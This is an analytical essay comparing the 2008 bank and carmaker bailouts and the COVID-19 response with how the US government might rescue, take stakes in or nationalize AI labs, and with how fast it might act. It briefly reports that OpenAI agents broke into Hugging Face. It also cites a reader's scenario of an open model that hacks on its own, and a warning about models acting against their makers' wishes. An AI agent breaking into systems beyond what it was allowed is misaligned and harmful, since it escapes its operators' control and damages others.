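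A week later officials failed to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, and let it go bankrupt. They later said they had no legal way to save it. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the lawyer Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, attributes the decision more to political anger over the earlier rescues. But the next day, 16 September, the Federal Reserve lent up to $85 billion to AIG, which had insured banks against losses on mortgage securities, in return for 79.9 per cent of the company.

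Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7 per cent that day. The Senate passed an amended version, the House accepted it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it within hours. Paulson soon changed his mind about how to use the money. On 13 October he called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed them to sell the government $125 billion of preferred shares, which pay dividends but carry no ordinary voting rights.

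The carmakers had to wait until December for help. The Senate blocked a bill to rescue them, but eight days later Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the bank fund. President Obama's officials pushed out General Motors' chief executive in March 2009 and then steered both companies through bankruptcy in about forty days each.

| Firm | Date of first step | Form of intervention | Government's stake | Exit |
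|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | March 2008 | Emergency loan, then a subsidised sale | None | Loan repaid in 2012 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 2008 | Conservatorship | Rights to 79.9% of each | None by the end of 2025 |
| Lehman Brothers | September 2008 | None | None | – |
| AIG | September 2008 | Loan in return for shares | 79.9%, later 92% | December 2012 |
| Nine large banks | October 2008 | Purchase of preferred shares | No ordinary votes, though later about a third of Citigroup | Citigroup in December 2010, most others in 2009 |
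| Chrysler | December 2008 | Loan, then managed bankruptcy | About 10% | July 2011 |
| General Motors | December 2008 | Loan, then managed bankruptcy | 61% | December 2013 |

Two of Paulson's officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, had written a plan titled "Break the Glass" in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, though Paulson's request looked improvised. The plan proposed buying $500 billion of mortgage assets and listed buying shares in banks among the alternatives. The Treasury adopted both policies that autumn. Lasting regulation took until 21 July 2010, 22 months after the bankruptcy, when Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for large financial firms.

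### What the rescues cost

The Congressional Budget Office, which Swagel now directs, published the final accounts of the $700 billion fund (CBO 2024). The Treasury paid out $444 billion, at a net cost of $31 billion. The rescues of companies roughly broke even. The fund made $16 billion on bank shares and another $8 billion on extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America, but lost $15 billion on AIG and $12 billion on the carmakers. Grants to help people keep their homes cost $31 billion.

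Nobody could have counted on that result in April 2009, when the Congressional Budget Office expected a cost of $356 billion, according to *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP* by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. The totals also depend on what one includes. The Treasury reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion on AIG because it counted the Federal Reserve's loans and the shares that came with them. Scherer objects that favorable accounts of the bailouts leave out the $787 billion stimulus that Congress passed in 2009 to repair the damage to the economy.

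### From banks to AI labs

If the government treated a failing AI lab as it treated AIG, it would act within days, demand shares in return for its money and sell them a few years later. It would step in because the lab's failure threatened other firms. Officials saved AIG because they feared for the banks on the other side of its contracts, not for the sake of its insurance business.

Officials could rescue a failing financial firm overnight only because the Federal Reserve already had the power to lend. The carmakers had to wait until three months after Lehman's bankruptcy, because no agency had both the money and the authority to help them until Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program. In this respect a frontier lab is more like a carmaker than a bank. The Dodd-Frank Act barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing company, and the act's procedure for winding up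 large firms covers only financial ones. To put money into a lab, the White House would need either a new law or funds that Congress had provided for another purpose.

A big technology company could buy a failing AI lab over a weekend, as JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns, and the competition authorities could decline to object. A rich buyer might want the lab without a subsidy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer calls such a purchase a covert bailout, a term he takes from the law professor Cheryl Block, because the government helps by suspending its usual rules. In 2008 officials encouraged several such purchases, and the largest banks came out of the crisis larger. Forecasters who concentrate on nationalization may be neglecting the possibility that a failed lab ends up inside Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

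Suppose a frontier lab went bankrupt on 1 March 2028 and the government let it fail. If events then followed the same timetable as after Lehman's collapse, the next large firm in trouble would get public money on 2 March, provided that some agency had the authority to pay. Congress would create a rescue fund by 19 March, and the government would be buying shares in the biggest companies by 30 March. Lasting rules for the industry would come in January 2030. But if the lab's failure corresponded to that of Bear Stearns, the first firm to collapse, the rescue law would not pass until 20 September 2028.

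### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. Lenders did not know how long data centres would stay useful. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that a federal "backstop" would "really drop the cost of the financing". OpenAI's planned expansion would cost more than $1 trillion. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that Friar wrote that evening that the company was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

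David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, the others would take its place. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then rejected a bailout too. By 7 November, unnamed officials were saying that the idea was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) quotes her letter to Sacks and another official. "We have seen this before," she wrote, comparing the labs to borrowers who make risky bets and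 then demand that taxpayers save the economy from the consequences.

Friar had asked for cheaper credit for a growing company, arranged in advance, which was different from the rescues of 2008. A closer model is the 1971 rescue of Lockheed, an aerospace firm near bankruptcy. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans and took no ownership, and the measure passed the Senate by a single vote. Scherer calls it the purest case of a strategic rescue, since supporters argued that the country needed its largest defence contractor and did not claim that Lockheed's failure would start a panic. An AI lab whose models the Pentagon relied on could also argue that the country needed it.

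The administration's promise not to bail out AI is weaker evidence than it looks. Scherer notes that a few weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The two statements are consistent if one lab can safely fail but the whole industry cannot. Officials similarly hoped that Lehman could fail safely because markets had had six months to prepare.

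### Who would be hurt if a lab failed

The labs and their financial obligations have grown quickly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic had also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

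Customers would probably suffer least if an AI company collapsed, because most could switch to a rival's model. Few employees would lose their jobs. Scherer counts roughly 4,000 people at OpenAI, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008.

The companies that build and rent out data centres would suffer far more. Much of Anthropic's $895 billion pays for services that suppliers have yet to deliver, so it is not an ordinary debt. Those suppliers, however, have bought chips and borrowed money expecting to be paid. They could rent the machines to someone else, but the price would fall sharply if every lab were cutting back at once. Scherer expects many data-centre loans to come due in 2029 and 2030, when the chips may already be out of date, whereas the cables a bankrupt telephone company left behind worked for decades.

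*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes how losses from an AI crash could spread through the economy. Much of the lending for AI comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and invest on behalf of pension funds, life insurers and retirement savers. Chipmakers and cloud companies also own parts of the labs that buy from them, so trouble at one company spreads quickly to the others. The seven largest technology companies make up about 35 per cent of the American stock market. A fall like the one after the internet boom of the 1990s could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, compared with $17 trillion in the 2008 crisis.

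Ramzanali distinguishes an industry bust like the one in 2000, where technology workers and shareholders take most of the losses, from an economy-wide crash, where lenders pull back from every kind of business. Only the crash resembles 2008, and it requires the losses to reach institutions that hold other people's money. It is uncertain whether they would, partly because so much of the lending is private. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that the rating agency Fitch listed an AI market correction among the main short-term risks to financial markets in the third quarter of 2026.

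The failure of Anthropic or OpenAI alone would therefore resemble Lehman's only if investors took it as a sign that the other AI companies were in trouble too. If they decided that the company had been badly run, Sacks would be right, and rivals would absorb its business.

### The case against a rescue

Scherer sorts the arguments for any bailout into claims that the firm is important and claims that it deserves help, and rejects both for AI. He thinks the comparison with banks fails because technology companies do not hold the deposits that people use to pay bills. A court can freeze a software company's assets for months while the company reorganises, but if it did the same to a large bank, the bank's customers could not pay their staff. Albergotti (2025) similarly argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that failure is normal in the technology industry and that no firm in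 it is too big to fail.

Scherer argues that if the labs and their investors ask for help, they cannot blame bad luck, as the airlines could after the 2001 terrorist attacks, because they inflated expectations themselves. He worries most about a "lucky recession", in which a war or other outside shock starts the downturn and the AI companies can present themselves as its victims. He would let failing companies fail and spend public money on workers and the wider economy.

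Scherer's case against bailing out a lab is strong, except for the claim that generative AI doesn't matter much for national security or growth because it breaks down on even moderately complex tasks. The models of late 2026 can complete programming work that would take a skilled person more than a day. Whether or not Scherer is right, officials who believe the country is in a race with China will act on their own view of the technology.

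Scherer's history also gives reason to doubt his hopes. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed, and most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. Wealthy clients from the technology industry spent a weekend warning of disaster. By Sunday evening regulators had agreed to protect every deposit, at an estimated cost of $20 billion. Scherer thinks the bank didn't deserve this because it was not important enough and was partly to blame for its failure. If he is right, officials can approve a rescue without a good argument for it when the people asking are well connected and there are only two days to decide.

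The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government is already bailing out AI companies through tax credits, purchases, export deals and direct investment. Almost any industrial policy would count as a bailout under this definition, which limits the definition's use in forecasting. But it draws attention to the help a government can give without a crisis or a vote.

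In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He wrote it after readers of an earlier column mistook his call for nationalization for a call for a bailout. One reader had pointed out that France paid huge sums for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman answers that the owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and should get "$20 and bus fare". He proposes using the Defense Production Act, as he also did in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars.

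Ackerman's price is realistic only after a crash, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A large AIG shareholder sued over the government's 79.9 per cent stake in the company, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers. He awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that the shareholder had no right to bring it. The government can pay very little for a company on the edge of bankruptcy, but a lab that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars would cost about that much.

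### 2008 in scenarios of an AI crisis

Writers who imagine a financial crisis caused by AI usually refer to 2008 to explain how the next crisis would differ. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 that unsettled stock markets when it appeared, describes AI agents replacing office workers, who then stop spending and struggle to pay their mortgages. According to the memo, the loans in 2008 "were bad on day one", while those in 2028 were good loans to people who later lost their incomes, a problem that lower interest rates cannot fix. Congress debates payments to displaced workers and a public claim on AI profits but has enacted neither by the end of the memo.

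In CitriniResearch's scenario, nobody rescues or seizes an AI lab, because the labs are prospering even as protesters blockade their offices. The crisis happens because AI works too well, whereas Scherer and Ramzanali fear that AI will earn too little. A forecaster has to specify which kind of crash they expect before applying the 2008 precedent, because in CitriniResearch's scenario the firms that need rescuing would be lenders and insurers.

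Bayesian Investor's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It supposes that half of all workers lose their jobs around 2030 while rapid growth pushes interest rates to about 30 per cent. Banks hold mortgages and bonds that pay far less, so the market value of those assets falls by at least 60 per cent and depositors leave. The post expects politicians to have the Federal Reserve buy up to $18 trillion of bank assets that are worth about $6 trillion. Creating $10 trillion to pay for this would expand the monetary base, the money issued by the central bank, by a little under 200 per cent, compared with just over 150 per cent between 2008 and 2010. The post doubts that either 2008 or the pandemic is an adequate guide to the inflation that would follow.

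In New Consensus' *Three Futures*, AI replaces a quarter of workers over five years, and the government tries corporate bailouts along with its other usual tools. The bailouts fail because companies spend the money on more machines. In AI 2027, the state's role grows without any financial rescue. None of these stories follows the AIG precedent, which suggests that the government would acquire a lab because the lab had run out of money.

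### Intel, a stake without a panic

In 2025 the government bought a stake in Intel, a large American chipmaker, without a crisis. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to China. On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, about a sixth below the market price. The money came from grants that Congress had already provided for making chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions.

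Intel had lost heavily the year before, but it was not about to collapse, and nobody argued that its failure would spread to other firms. By April 2026 the government was the largest shareholder in both Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). The government no longer needs an emergency to take shares in a company, so forecasters who wait for a crisis like Lehman's collapse before predicting public ownership may be too late.

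In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). OpenAI would donate its shares to a public wealth fund, and Anthropic was staying out. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing." In July Altman was reportedly proposing that the leading AI companies each give a 5 per cent stake to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's stake would be worth $42 billion at the $840 billion valuation that Scherer cites.

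Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than Trump, while some conservatives objected to any government stake in AI labs. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, warned in November that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. That is doubtful for a passive holding of 5 per cent, which would not let officials choose a chief executive or stop a training run. The holding is more likely to matter in a later crisis, because a government that owned part of a lab would lose money if the lab failed and would have one more reason to save it.

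### Dangerous companies and failing companies

In 2008 the government dealt with firms that were desperate for money. AIG's directors gave up most of the company because they expected to file for bankruptcy otherwise. A lab that frightens officials is unlikely to need a rescue, because a model that can break into power grids could probably also do a lot of profitable work. The bailouts are no precedent for the compulsory orders the government would have to use if the lab's owners refused public money.

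Bankruptcy would not remove the danger either, because the weights of a lab's models would still exist after the company stopped paying its staff. Creditors would want the court to sell the weights to the highest bidder, perhaps quickly. Five days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, a court approved the sale of its main American business to Barclays, a British bank. The government could block a foreign buyer on security grounds, but a domestic buyer might have weaker safeguards than the original lab. The people who protected the models could also leave during the proceedings. The Pentagon might therefore worry about a lab's bankruptcy even if the Treasury did not.

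This gives some support to people who see financial distress as the easiest route to state ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The companies' researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, and public utilities would run the data centres. Executives and investors would get no special payments. Ramzanali has a related plan to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, and thinks any relief for companies should bring the public a proportionate benefit, such as shares.

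Tooze points out that a takeover would hit shareholders' savings. After a crash, that would no longer apply, because the savings would already be gone and the owners would have little left to defend. The proposals of Ramzanali, Schneier and Sanders would also already be written, much as "Break the Glass" was by April 2008.

After buying a lab, the government would still have to want to keep it. Obama's officials called themselves reluctant shareholders, left most business decisions to the companies' managers and had sold everything in the table except Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by the end of 2013. The government would also have to keep the lab's staff. Schneier and Sanders propose paying researchers on civil service scales and letting dissatisfied ones leave. If any rival were still hiring, a lab might lose most of its value within a month as staff left, whereas General Motors would still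 have had its factories.

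## COVID-19

COVID-19 is the precedent that most people now writing about AI remember firsthand. The federal government wasted much of the first ten weeks of the outbreak. Within two weeks of declaring a national emergency, it enacted the largest relief law in American history. By the end of 2020, it had authorized two vaccines. It did not take over any large companies, as it had in 2008.

### From the first reports to the first vaccine

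On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization picked up a notice from health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, confirmed the first American case three weeks later. On 31 January the health secretary declared a public health emergency, and President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from entering the country.

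In February, the CDC sent state laboratories kits for a test it had designed, and many of them found within days that one component gave unreliable results. Emergency rules required other laboratories to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using their own tests, and the FDA did not relax that requirement until 29 February. As a result, officials had little idea for most of the month how far the virus had spread. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* attributes the slow response in the US and abroad partly to real uncertainty about how the virus spread, and partly to a failure to see that the outbreak had already passed a threshold.

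The National Security Council's staff had written a 69-page playbook for outbreaks in 2016, and in 2019 the health department rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials made little use of either in 2020. This makes it less certain that a playbook would have kept the domestic agencies from failing before the 2001 attacks, when they had none.

| Step | Date | Days after first reports | Who acted |
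|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | 31 | Health secretary |
| CDC acknowledges that its test kits are faulty | 12 February | 43 | CDC |
| First emergency money, $8.3 billion | 6 March | 66 | Congress and president |
| National emergency | 13 March | 73 | President |
| First order under the Defense Production Act | 18 March | 78 | President |
| First statewide stay-at-home order | 19 March | 79 | Governor of California |
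| CARES Act, $2.2 trillion | 27 March | 87 | Congress and president |
| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May | 136 | President |
| First vaccine authorization | 11 December | 346 | FDA |

The CARES Act passed the Senate 96 to 0. It sent up to $1,200 to most adults, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and offered small businesses $349 billion in loans they would not have to repay if they kept their staff.

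Trump was slower to compel companies to act than to give them money. He invoked the Defense Production Act on 18 March but said he would use it only in the worst case. On 27 March he ordered the health secretary to use it to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do. Twelve days later the government announced that it would buy 30,000 of them from the company for $489 million.

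### The governors' lockdowns

Governors, mayors and county officials, not the federal government, ordered the lockdowns, because the Constitution leaves general power over public health to the states. The White House published guidelines on 16 March that advised people to avoid gatherings and work from home, but they were not binding. The CDC later counted 42 states and territories that had ordered residents to stay at home by the end of May. Iowa, Arkansas, South Dakota and a few others never issued such an order.

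In April 2020, Trump claimed total authority over reopening the country. Three days later he told the governors that they would make their own decisions.

Governors ordered the shutdowns of 2020, so those shutdowns don't show that the president has the power to shut down data centres. The closest parallel would be an order from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In 2020 the president had good political reasons to leave unpopular closures to the states, but the federal government has tried to stop states from making their own rules on AI, so it would probably fight such an order.

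### Aschenbrenner's argument from March 2020

Aschenbrenner bases the central programme in his forecast on the history of the atomic bomb, but the bomb project took years to get going, so he uses the COVID-19 pandemic to support the speed he predicts. In Situational Awareness, he recalls despairing in late February 2020, when infections were growing exponentially and he expected hospitals to collapse. Almost nobody took the threat seriously, and New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Aschenbrenner bought masks and bet against the stock market.

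Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He concludes that officials find it too hard to see where exponential growth is heading, but act with extraordinary force once the threat is close enough. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt", and expects the next few years in AI to feel similar.

He puts the amount of money at "literally >10% of GDP". The CARES Act's $2.2 trillion was 10.3 per cent of 2019 GDP, which was about $21.4 trillion, so he is right on that measure. But the Congressional Budget Office put the law's net cost at about $1.7 trillion, or 8 per cent, because it expected much of the lending to be repaid. Two smaller laws from earlier in March and another from 24 April bring the total net cost to about $2.4 trillion, or 11 per cent, so the claim is also right on net cost if "a few weeks" includes the end of April.

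Ten per cent of GDP today would be around $3 trillion, about what Aschenbrenner expects Congress to approve for chips and power. But the 2020 money mostly went to people and firms who could spend it at once, and the Treasury began sending payments within about three weeks. Power stations and chip factories cannot be built that quickly, so the CARES Act shows how fast Congress can promise a very large sum but is little evidence of how fast The Project could use it.

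Aschenbrenner also thinks the stock market helped alert people to the pandemic. American shares lost about a third of their value between 19 February and 23 March 2020. For AI, he expects a rising market to alert people, with companies worth $10 trillion and "AI mania" everywhere. The parallel is odd because a crash costs constituents money and so frightens members of Congress, whereas a boom gives members a reason to leave the companies alone.

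Others doubt that the government did anything so extraordinary in 2020. One reader of a memo on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, wrote that the United States had removed only some of the obstacles to vaccine development and had passed up cheap, low-risk measures that would have helped a great deal. His examples of real mobilisation were the Second World War and perhaps the response to Sputnik. The aftermath supports his view, since Congress never set up an independent commission like the one that investigated the 2001 attacks and created no new department, even though COVID-19 has killed more than a million Americans.

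### Days or doublings

Aschenbrenner compares the exponential growth of COVID-19 with that of AI, so a forecaster might try to use the growth rates to predict when the US government will act on AI. The United States had reported about 50 deaths when Trump declared the national emergency on 13 March 2020, and about 1,600 when he signed the CARES Act two weeks later.

number of doublings = log₂(1,600 ÷ 50) = 5

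Deaths were therefore doubling every 2.8 days. Trackers reported slightly different counts, but starting from 40 deaths would add only about a third of a doubling.

The measure of AI progress most like a COVID-19 death count comes from METR, an organisation that tests models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

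equivalent AI lag = 5 × 3.6 months = 18 months

Suppose the president declares an AI emergency on 1 March 2028. Congress would pass its rescue law on 15 March if the lag carries over in calendar time, or in September 2029 if it carries over in doublings. In the second case, models would by then handle tasks 32 times as long. METR gives 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026, and five doublings from there would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

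The estimated lag also depends on the doubling time. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, put the doubling time at five to seven months in February 2026, which would make the lag 25 to 35 months. The essay also describes how, on the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that it was about to flatten. Forecasters usually shorten historical lags because AI moves fast, but this conversion makes the lag about 39 times longer because the virus spread much faster than AI advances.

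The right conversion depends on why Congress took two weeks. Frightened legislators may need that long to write a bill, argue over it and vote, in which case the estimate for AI is also two weeks, almost regardless of how fast the threat grows. Or Congress may have acted because the threat had grown 32-fold since the president called it an emergency, and the bill would have stalled at 200 deaths. In that case, the estimate for AI is five doublings, however long they take. The events of March 2020 fit both explanations because the five doublings took two weeks, so only a crisis that grew at a different speed could show which is right.

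The rest of 2020 provides something close to that, and the result is discouraging. On 15 May, with nearly 90,000 Americans dead, the House passed another relief bill worth about $3 trillion, but the Senate did not take it up. Trump signed the next large relief law, worth about $900 billion, on 27 December, when the toll had passed 330,000. This lag of 226 days was sixteen times as long as the March lag, but the toll doubled slightly less than twice, which was less than half the number of doublings in the March lag. Neither counting days nor counting doublings would have predicted it. The parties disagreed about how much to spend, an election was approaching, and the first round of payments had reduced the urgency.

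### Is it February 2020 again?

In February 2026, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* to recall February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He believed that AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence came mainly from his own work, where he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to a finished product that the AI had tested itself. According to Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, the essay was read more than 70 million times.

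Shumer was writing about jobs and made no prediction about the US government. He advised people to pay for a better model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up savings. A forecaster can still test his comparison with COVID-19. Three weeks after February 2026 nothing had shut down, and by December there was still no emergency law. But the virus's pace gives 7.5 doublings in three weeks, and the same number of doublings at AI's pace of 3.6 months each would take until May 2028. Measured that way, the analogy is not yet overdue. This should make people suspicious of the method, since a forecaster who can choose the timescale afterwards can defend almost any analogy for years.

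Several critics thought he was wrong to compare AI to COVID-19. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complained that he named no mechanism of harm apart from job losses. Pavón pointed out that the virus spread regardless of institutions, whereas AI has to get through procurement, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations before it changes much. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, accepted that AI was improving exponentially but expected its effects to come in separate waves, each slowed by bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. He added that anyone could catch COVID-19, while better coding agents have little effect on a surgeon whose patients still want a human to operate.

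If Coogan is right, Washington may never face a sudden AI crisis like the two weeks in March 2020. Programmers would face a crisis in one year and accountants in another, and Congress could treat each as a problem for one industry. His objection is weaker for a sudden attack or accident, which would not depend on how quickly companies adopt AI.

*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, the memo that drew the sceptical comment about 2020, argues that officials in a crisis have no time to think, so they use what they already know. It was written for an event in early 2026 and posted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve in 2008, had spent his academic career studying financial panics. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, had three decades of experience and contacts to draw on in 2020.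 The memo reports that many people who expect an AI crisis within two or three years have no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know there. It recommends that every AI policy group write a list of specific tasks for its one to three most likely crises and update it twice a year.

Milton Friedman argued that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas already available. The response to COVID-19 suggests that it also depends on who advises the White House, since the 2016 pandemic playbook went unused while Anthony Fauci took part in White House meetings. A forecaster should therefore look at which people the White House would call, as well as which proposals exist.

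Another reader of the memo described a crisis that could provoke a crude response. In this scenario, someone releases an open model, which anybody can download, that matches Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. Thousands of new hackers attack targets that cannot defend themselves, and the damage causes a recession. The reader did not know how officials would react, but someone who replied expected the public to demand a ban on open models. Such a ban would be dramatic and easy to explain, but it would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. The person who replied also predicted that officials would treat the crisis as a security problem and neglect the separate danger of models that act against their makers' wishes.

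### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, July 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes copying Operation Warp Speed, which even critics of the pandemic response tend to admire. He suggests that the government define a target for advanced AI, write the tests for it, and fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. The government would also coordinate computing power, protect the labs from foreign spies, and form partnerships with allies. He is certain that, with the right coordination, the country would reach the target in one year.

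Laye took the target from a forecasting exercise in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to suppose that the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it. A project counts only if the government decides when training starts and stops and receives the finished model.

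The average answer was 34 per cent, with forecasters averaging 28 per cent and policy experts 40 per cent. Participants were very unsure, giving an average 90 per cent range of 11 to 61 per cent, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds.

| How the government would lead | Average probability |
|---|---|
| It coordinates several labs in one project | 14% |
| It signs a contract with one private lab | 9% |
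| It builds the system in its own laboratory | 4% |
| It nationalizes a project midway | 4% |
| It legally compels one lab to build the system | 3% |

Laye overstates this result by reading it as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project is "not feasible". One chance in three is far from impossible, and the most likely form of the project, a group of labs under government coordination, is close to what Aschenbrenner predicts. Laye's account of the participants' reasons is better supported. Four of the eleven thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought it would move too slowly to have a project running in time.

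The exercise gives no probability for Laye's own plan. Under Warp Speed, the companies kept control of their vaccines and the government helped pay for them. An AI programme modelled on Warp Speed would fail the workshop's first condition, because the labs would still decide when to train. It would fall within the other 66 per cent, along with every future in which the government does nothing.

Whether the model suits AI depends on how Warp Speed worked. Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before they expand production, because most candidates fail and the doses would be wasted. The government took on that risk by backing six candidates, based on three technologies, and paying for doses before anyone knew which would work. Groves had similarly built several kinds of uranium plant at once. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and doses. Pfizer took no federal money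 for development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine was authorized. It became the programme's first authorized vaccine, seven months after the programme began.

Those vaccines, however, built on years of work on related viruses by government and company scientists, and Moderna had a design within days of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Warp Speed also fell far short of its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021.

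Unlike the vaccine makers, the frontier labs have private money for data centres and paying customers waiting, so they would gain little from a guaranteed government purchase. The FDA asked for a vaccine at least 50 per cent more effective than a placebo, and AI has no test as clear. Laye wants officials to write one, which may be the most useful part of his plan.

The analogy is also confused, because Laye's programme would speed up the technology that people are alarmed about, whereas Warp Speed sped up the remedy. The Warp Speed model better suits products with few buyers and a large public benefit, such as software that repairs the flaws AI hackers exploit, or stronger protection for model weights. Laye does call for the latter, because the workshop's participants had also worried about spies.

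### Deaths that anyone could count

In March 2020, people could follow the disaster every evening on television. Most infections went undetected because the tests were faulty, but the deaths and the crowded hospitals in New York were plain to see. Even a legislator who knew nothing about epidemiology could see that the figures were getting worse from one day to the next.

Outside specialist circles, AI progress has no equivalent of the daily COVID-19 counts. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares each new generation of models to racing cars that all look like a blur to a trackside spectator, whether they are going 150 miles an hour or 400. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete comes closest to a daily count, but the public can't see an increase from 14 hours to 27 the way it could see hospitals filling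 up. METR also finds progress harder to measure as models improve.

One participant in the forecasting workshop raised the same difficulty. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* records the view that a tenfold speed-up in AI research may not grab officials' attention, and that they may react only to a later milestone. If so, officials would become alarmed only after the event that matters most, and even a response as fast as the one in March 2020 could be too late. Visible harm, such as a wave of hacked hospitals or a sharp rise in unemployment, would remove this problem because news programs could report the numbers.

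### Willing recipients

The CARES Act passed quickly in large part because households, small businesses, hospitals and airlines all wanted the money, and no powerful industry had to give anything up. Even members of Congress who disliked government spending voted for it. A law that let officials stop a training run, or merge the leading labs, would take something valuable from rich companies that could hire lobbyists and go to court. The two weeks of March 2020 show how fast Congress can hand out money in an emergency, but they are a poor guide to how fast it would take control of anything.

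The COVID-19 precedent is most useful for the crisis that Shumer describes. If AI put millions of people out of work in a few months, Congress would have a recent and popular model for sending them cheques. The job losses would have to be sudden, though. The economy shed about 20 million jobs in April 2020 alone, but if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer people, employment may never fall enough in a single month to look like an emergency to Congress.

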